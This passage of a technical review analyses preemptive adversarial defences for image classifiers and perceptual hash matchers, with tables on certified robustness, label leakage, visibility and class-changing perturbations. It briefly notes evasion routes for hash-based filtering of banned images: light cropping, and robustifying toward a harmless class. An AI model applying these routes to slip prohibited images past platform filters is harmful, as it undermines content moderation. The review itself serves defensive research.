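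These defences, which Moon and colleagues published in 2022, are both preemptive and certified. A year later, Frosio and Kautz presented A⁵ as the first certified preemptive defence and wrote that Moon and colleagues' method provides no certification, which is wrong as stated. A⁵ does appear to be the first to lower a certified bound directly during the search, and its proofs, unlike smoothing certificates, hold with certainty and for an ordinary classifier.

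Smoothing may also relax the requirement that the classifier already be robust. Moon and colleagues' smoothed networks were trained on Gaussian noise rather than attacks. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, robustification raised their accuracy from 8.61% to 57.24% under PGD attacks of ℓ2 size 3.0, repeated from ten random starts. There is no proof that this accuracy holds against other attacks, and attacks on smoothed classifiers are hard to run well because the attacker has to estimate gradients through the noise. Still, the gain is far larger than any reported above for an ordinary network.

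### Hardening images for perceptual hashing

A perceptual hash turns an image into a short code, so that similar images get similar codes. Platforms use these hashes to recognise copies of known pictures, including banned ones. An attacker tries to alter a copy just enough that it no longer matches. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies robustification to this problem with a system called DualShield.

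DualShield changes the reference picture before publication, a step called hardening in the paper. It searches for the change in 200 steps, within an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255. The search raises the match score for slightly altered copies, including some produced by a short simulated attack, and penalises matches with unrelated pictures. When someone later uploads a picture, the platform adds noise with σ = 0.10 to both the reference and the upload, compares their hashes, and takes a majority vote over many repetitions. This differs slightly from Definition 2, where the classifier is fixed. Here the decision rule compares each upload with the reference, so hardening the reference changes both the attacker's starting point and the rule.

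Sun and colleagues tested eight hashes with smoothing alone and with both measures. The attack columns give average success rates over ℓ2 budgets of 40, 90 and 180.

| Variant | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success | Mean certified ℓ2 radius | Pairs certified at radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hash | 98.6% | 20.6% | none for six of the eight | none for six of the eight |
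| Smoothing | 43.8% | 18.0% | 0.252 | 82% |
| Smoothing and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% | 0.299 | 100% |

Smoothing accounts for most of the certified radius and more than half of the drop in successful white-box attacks. Hardening provides nearly all the protection against black-box attacks and helps the weakest hashes most, raising NeuralHash's mean radius from 0.169 to 0.299. No experiment tested hardening without smoothing, so these figures measure only what hardening adds to a smoothed matcher.

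The radius of about 0.3 comes from the test settings. With σ = 0.10, 5,000 noisy comparisons and 99.9% confidence, the largest certifiable radius is 0.2993, even if every comparison is a match. After hardening, seven of the eight hashes averaged exactly this value. With 100,000 comparisons the maximum would be about 0.38, so hardening may add more than the table shows. Two hashes, C-PDNA and C-PDQ, had already reached the maximum with smoothing alone. This is worthless for C-PDQ, which matched every pair of unrelated pictures in these tests and so would also match any picture an attacker had altered.

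A radius of 0.3 is also tiny for these pictures. Each has 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 values, and the certificate covers changing only about 5,800 of them by a single step of 1/255. The smallest attacks in the tests were more than 130 times the certified radius. The evidence that attacks succeed less often therefore comes only from the attacks that Sun and colleagues tried, as it does for Moon and colleagues' unsmoothed classifiers.

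Hardening also made some hashes worse at recognising copies with innocent edits. The hash SSCD originally missed 2% of copies after a light crop that kept 90% of each side. It missed 35% with smoothing and 79% with both smoothing and hardening, so trimming the edges of a banned picture would usually have evaded the hardened matcher without any attack.

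## What a defensive perturbation can carry: labels, mistakes and visible change

Definition 2 limits only the size of a defender's change to a picture. Within ε_D, the defender can write the class name into the pixels, strengthen a wrong classification or alter what the picture shows, and still obtain a valid certificate.

### Results that depend on the true label

Version O of A⁵ receives the true label of each test picture, while version RC does not. Their results differ most on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Frosio and Kautz used a defence budget of 16/255 there, with a classifier trained against attacks of 1/255.

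| Method | True label at test time | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | no | 75.33% | 80.39% | 84.80% |
| O | yes | 18.14% | 21.24% | 25.08% |
| RC, which also retrains the classifier | no | 71.50% | 75.19% | 78.54% |

O cannot be expected to reach an error of 18% in deployment, because it needs the true label of each picture. If a camera had that label, it could send the label instead of a perturbed picture. The classifier alone gets 24.67% of the pictures right, and O raises this to 81.86%. So for at least 57 of every 100 pictures, the classifier is wrong without O, and O needs the label to move the picture toward the right class. If O used the classifier's own prediction instead, it would push each picture further into the class already predicted, and accuracy would stay near 24.67%.

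O's result still shows that, for three quarters of the test pictures, the classifier has a certifiably robust point of the correct class within 16/255, so the hard part is finding the right direction without a label. Frosio and Kautz observe that O finds "class specific patterns" on this dataset, which they take as a sign that a general rule is hard for a robustifier to learn.

A classifier with chance-level accuracy on ordinary pictures can score well on pictures perturbed using their true labels. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) trained a network on TinyImageNet pictures with random labels. It classified 0.48% of ordinary test pictures correctly. After they perturbed each picture by up to 8/255 towards its true label, it classified 99.99% correctly. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a small untrained network with random weights rose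 from 8.56% to 99.56%. Tao and colleagues call these pictures hypocritical examples and worry that someone could use them to get a bad model through an acceptance test.

Perturbations could easily push those networks' predictions in any direction. Training a classifier to resist attacks also makes helpful perturbations less effective, but Tao and colleagues found that on networks trained this way, perturbations towards the true class still succeed much more often than attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class.

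### A code in the pixels

If the defender and the classifier can use the same code, the defender can encode the label in the image so that it survives attack. The following construction is only an illustration, and nobody has found A⁵ doing this.

Suppose there are two classes, with ε_D = 32/255 and ε_A = 8/255, and the defender changes a single 8-bit pixel value from 0 to 255. For class 0, the defender rounds the value to the nearest multiple of 64, using 255 in place of 256. For class 1, it rounds to the nearest odd multiple of 32 (32, 96, 160 or 224). A value of 100 becomes 128 for class 0 and 96 for class 1. Every value is within 32 steps of a code value for each class. If the distance is exactly 32, the defender moves 31 steps, because Definition 2 requires a change smaller than ε_D.

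The code values of the two classes alternate, about 32 steps apart, so a classifier that picks the class of the nearest code value tolerates changes of nearly 16/255. Even with an occasional missing step and the substitution of 255, any attack below 15/255 fails, which is almost twice the attack budget. Ten classes need four such values out of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture, and 200 classes need eight.

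The defender can now be an ordinary network with no robustness. Wang and colleagues report a normally trained WideResNet-28-10 that classifies 94.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly without an attack and 0.0% under PGD. Suppose this network runs on the camera, classifies the clean picture and writes its answer into four pixel values. The certified accuracy of the whole system then equals the network's clean accuracy, 94.8%, so the certified error is 5.2%, compared with 42.76% for RC at the same budgets. The robustifier does the classifying, and the nominal classifier only decodes the result. If a picture came from someone without the defender's software, the decoder's answer would be unrelated to what the picture shows.

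The code is possible because ε_D is more than twice ε_A. Two pictures that are ε_A-robust for different classes must be at least 2ε_A apart. If a picture is already robust for one class, a defender with ε_D ≤ 2ε_A can't make it robust for another, so the defender can't write an arbitrary class on every picture. With ε_D ≤ ε_A, it can't robustly override the classifier's answer on any picture. The equal budgets in the experiments of Moon and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues therefore rule out the code. Frosio and Kautz's budgets allow it, since ε_D is three times ε_A on FashionMNIST, four times in the main CIFAR-10 comparison and ten times for the printed letters.

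The evidence is mostly against A⁵ having learned a full code of this kind. O and R can't install one because they leave the classifier unchanged, so they can only use patterns it already responds to. RC could, because it trains both networks together and its loss rewards a code as much as any other solution. But RC still misclassifies 35.26% of CIFAR-10 pictures without an attack, and its visible changes are mainly stronger contrast and colour. Its robustifier also computes each output from a patch of 13 by 13 pixels, which is too small to show most objects whole. It could still mark local evidence in a way that survives attack, which would be a mild form of code and arguably what a good robustifier should do.

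Networks learn such codes easily. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which Malhotra and colleagues added a noise pixel to training pictures according to their labels. The classifier learned to rely on that pixel's position more than on any other feature. Eykholt and colleagues also show that rounding can defend a classifier without adding information about the label, because the rounding is the same for every class. Rounding every pixel of a handwritten digit to black or white before classification raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 74.64% without adversarial training.

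Retraining on helpful perturbations also risks making the classifier less robust. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) proves, for a simple statistical model, that label-aligned perturbations in the training data can destroy the robustness that adversarial training would otherwise give. That result assumes an attacker chose the perturbations, which isn't the case in RC, but it is still a good reason to test a retrained classifier on unaltered pictures too.

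### Protecting the wrong class

A real defender has to guess the class, and the methods guess in different ways.

| Method | Class it protects | Effect of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| O | the true label | none, but a camera has no label |
| Moon and colleagues | the target classifier's answer on the clean picture | strengthens the target's own mistake |
| MSPD | the answer of a separate, accurate classifier | can turn the target's right answer into a wrong one |
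| R | no explicit class | can move the picture towards a wrong class without any record of a guess |

Moon and colleagues reason that uploaded pictures rarely have labels, so their algorithm uses the classifier's prediction instead. When the prediction is wrong, the algorithm tries to make the wrong answer harder to change. A mistake close to a decision boundary might otherwise disappear when the service compresses the picture or updates its network, but the defensive perturbation probably makes it more likely to persist.

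MSPD does correct mistakes. On one target, a PreActResNet-18, it raised accuracy without an attack from 84.1% to 91.6%. The target misclassified those extra pictures on its own, so their correct labels came from the defender's classifier. This is also label information, but it is legitimate because the defender has that classifier available when it needs it. Wang and colleagues found that true labels would help even more, but rightly call them impractical.

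R's guess at the true class is implicit. Training rewards R for helping the true class, but on a new picture it only applies what it has learned. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, the classifier misclassified 50.91% of the pictures that R had altered. Frosio and Kautz don't report how many of those wrong answers had certificates, which a user would want to know.

### Certificates for wrong labels

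A wrong answer can have a certificate too, as Cullen and colleagues pointed out, and attackers can produce certified mistakes on purpose. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes the Shadow Attack, which searches for a picture that the classifier assigns to a wrong class with as strong a certificate as possible. The search has no p-norm limit, but it penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, shifts in average colour and changes that differ between the colour channels, so the result tends to look like altered lighting.

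For CIFAR-10 classifiers smoothed with σ = 0.5, the attacked images had a mean certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. The attack was weaker on ImageNet at the same σ, where the mean radius was 0.38 for attacked images and 0.61 for natural ones, though Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten wrong classes there. They also attacked CROWN-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 from the same public release that supplied A⁵'s starting classifier. At 8/255, nine small networks certified a wrong label for 33% of the attacked images on average, but the right label for only 28% of the unaltered ones.

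The Shadow Attack on these networks is very close to version O with a wrong label. Both change the picture to lower the certified training loss for a chosen class, and verification doesn't depend on whether that class is correct. The attack doesn't break A⁵'s certificates, because its changes are larger than ε_A. The attack matters if someone tampers with the scene before the camera records it, or if the sender is dishonest. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter could run a robustifier towards a harmless class, and small amounts of noise wouldn't restore the correct classification.

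Certificates can also help conventional attackers. Cullen, Liu and Montague (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, used certificates to guide a search for adversarial examples and cut the median perturbation size by more than 10% compared with similar attacks.

Zargarbashi and colleagues report the certified ratio, which is the share of pictures with a certificate for any label, separately from the certified accuracy. The difference between the two is the share of pictures certified for a wrong label. Papers on robustification usually report only the certified accuracy or its complement, so readers cannot distinguish certified mistakes from pictures without a certificate.

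### How visible the changes are

Frosio and Kautz measured image quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for values between 0 and 1 is

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{mean squared change}}$$

in decibels (dB). Higher is better, and 6 dB more means that the typical change is half as large. These are their averages on CIFAR-10, with an assumed attack of 4/255:

| ε_D | Every value changed by ε_D | O | R | RC |
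|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 30.07 dB | 40.74 dB | 30.31 dB | 30.27 dB |
| 32/255 | 18.03 dB | 28.29 dB | 18.75 dB | 18.57 dB |

At ε_D = 32/255, O's typical change is about 10 steps of 1/255 and R's is about 29. R changes nearly every pixel by almost the full budget, with large areas of constant change, while O makes bigger changes only at scattered pixels. O, which uses the label, can protect more pictures than R with about a third of the typical change.

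PSNR alone can't show how bad R's pictures look, because a uniform increase in brightness and a layer of static can have the same PSNR. R mostly raises contrast and saturation, which people may not mind, but Frosio and Kautz didn't ask viewers about this.

Wang and colleagues had 20 people judge whether pictures altered by MSPD at 8/255 or by a PGD attack of the same size looked worse than the originals. Each method was applied to half of the 200 pictures, and some pictures were also sharpened, brightened, given more contrast or compressed. The reported rate of visible damage was 6 in 100 for MSPD and 20 in 100 for PGD. Without further processing, the rates were 1 in 20 and 3 in 20, a difference too small to mean much alone. The failures were mostly pictures with plain backgrounds, where faint texture is easier to see, and sharpening made them worse.

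This is decent evidence that MSPD is less visible than an attack with the same norm, but it doesn't cover A⁵'s images at 32/255, where each value can change by up to four times as much.

### When the true class changes

Everything so far assumes that the altered picture still shows what the original showed. Let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest picture that people would put in a different class. An attacked picture lies less than ε_D + ε_A from the original, so its true class is safe if

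$$\varepsilon_D + \varepsilon_A \le d(x).$$

If the budgets exceed this limit, Definition 2 can require the classifier to give an answer that people would call wrong. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls a picture an invariance-based adversarial example if its true class has changed but the classifier's answer has not.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured how large a budget this takes on MNIST. For each of 100 handwritten digits, a program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to resemble it as far as the budget permitted. They also made some changes by hand. A change counted as successful if more than 70% of the people labelling the result agreed on a new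 digit.

| ℓ∞ budget | Program | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A network with a certified accuracy of 87% for perturbations up to 0.4 agreed with the human labels on 60% of the program's pictures and 12% of the handmade ones. The certificates were valid, but they guaranteed that the network would keep predicting the original digit even when the picture had been changed to show a different one.

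Frosio and Kautz's MNIST tests go up to ε_A = 0.3 and ε_D = 0.4. A combined perturbation of 0.6 is enough to turn any digit into any other, because every possible picture lies within 0.6 of a digit drawn in light grey (0.6) on darker grey (0.4). The defender doesn't want to change the digit, but some of the digits that A⁵ failed to robustify were ambiguous even to a human observer. If a digit is halfway between a 4 and a 9, a large defensive perturbation can determine which one people see, and if R is wrong about the digit, it may make the wrong one clearer.

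Photographs are safer under an ℓ∞ limit. A limit of 32/255 lets the defender change each value by only an eighth of its range, which will rarely turn a ship into an airplane. An ℓ2 limit gives less protection. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photograph at an ℓ2 distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry in another at 22. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 photograph by 16/255 would leave the bird visible, yet the ℓ2 norm of that change is larger, at about 24.

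A better distance measure is unlikely to remove the problem completely. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always matches human judgments of class is as hard as solving the classification task, since a nearest-neighbour rule using that distance would be a perfect classifier. Training hasn't solved the problem either. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that no method at that time improved robustness to perturbations that change the true class while preserving robustness to ordinary attacks.

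### What an evaluation should report

A certified error is hard to interpret without the two budgets, so a paper should report both, along with the ratio ε_D/ε_A. A label code is possible in principle when this ratio is above 2, so the paper should also state whether the defender had the true label at test time. Results like O's belong in a separate table, as estimates of what a defender could achieve with perfect knowledge of the class.

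If a method retrains the classifier, the paper should also report that classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures, because a classifier that only decodes labels from the perturbation would score at chance on them. Frosio and Kautz don't report this accuracy for RC, although measuring it would take one run over the test set.

In Moon and colleagues' method and in MSPD, a known classifier supplies the label, so the defender's own accuracy is easy to report. If certified accuracy is close to that figure, the target classifier may be contributing very little. R has no explicit label to score, but it could be tested by computing the perturbation for an image of one class, adding it to an image of another, clipping the values to the valid range, and recording which of the two classes the classifier predicts. If it usually predicts the first image's class, the robustifier is doing the classifying.
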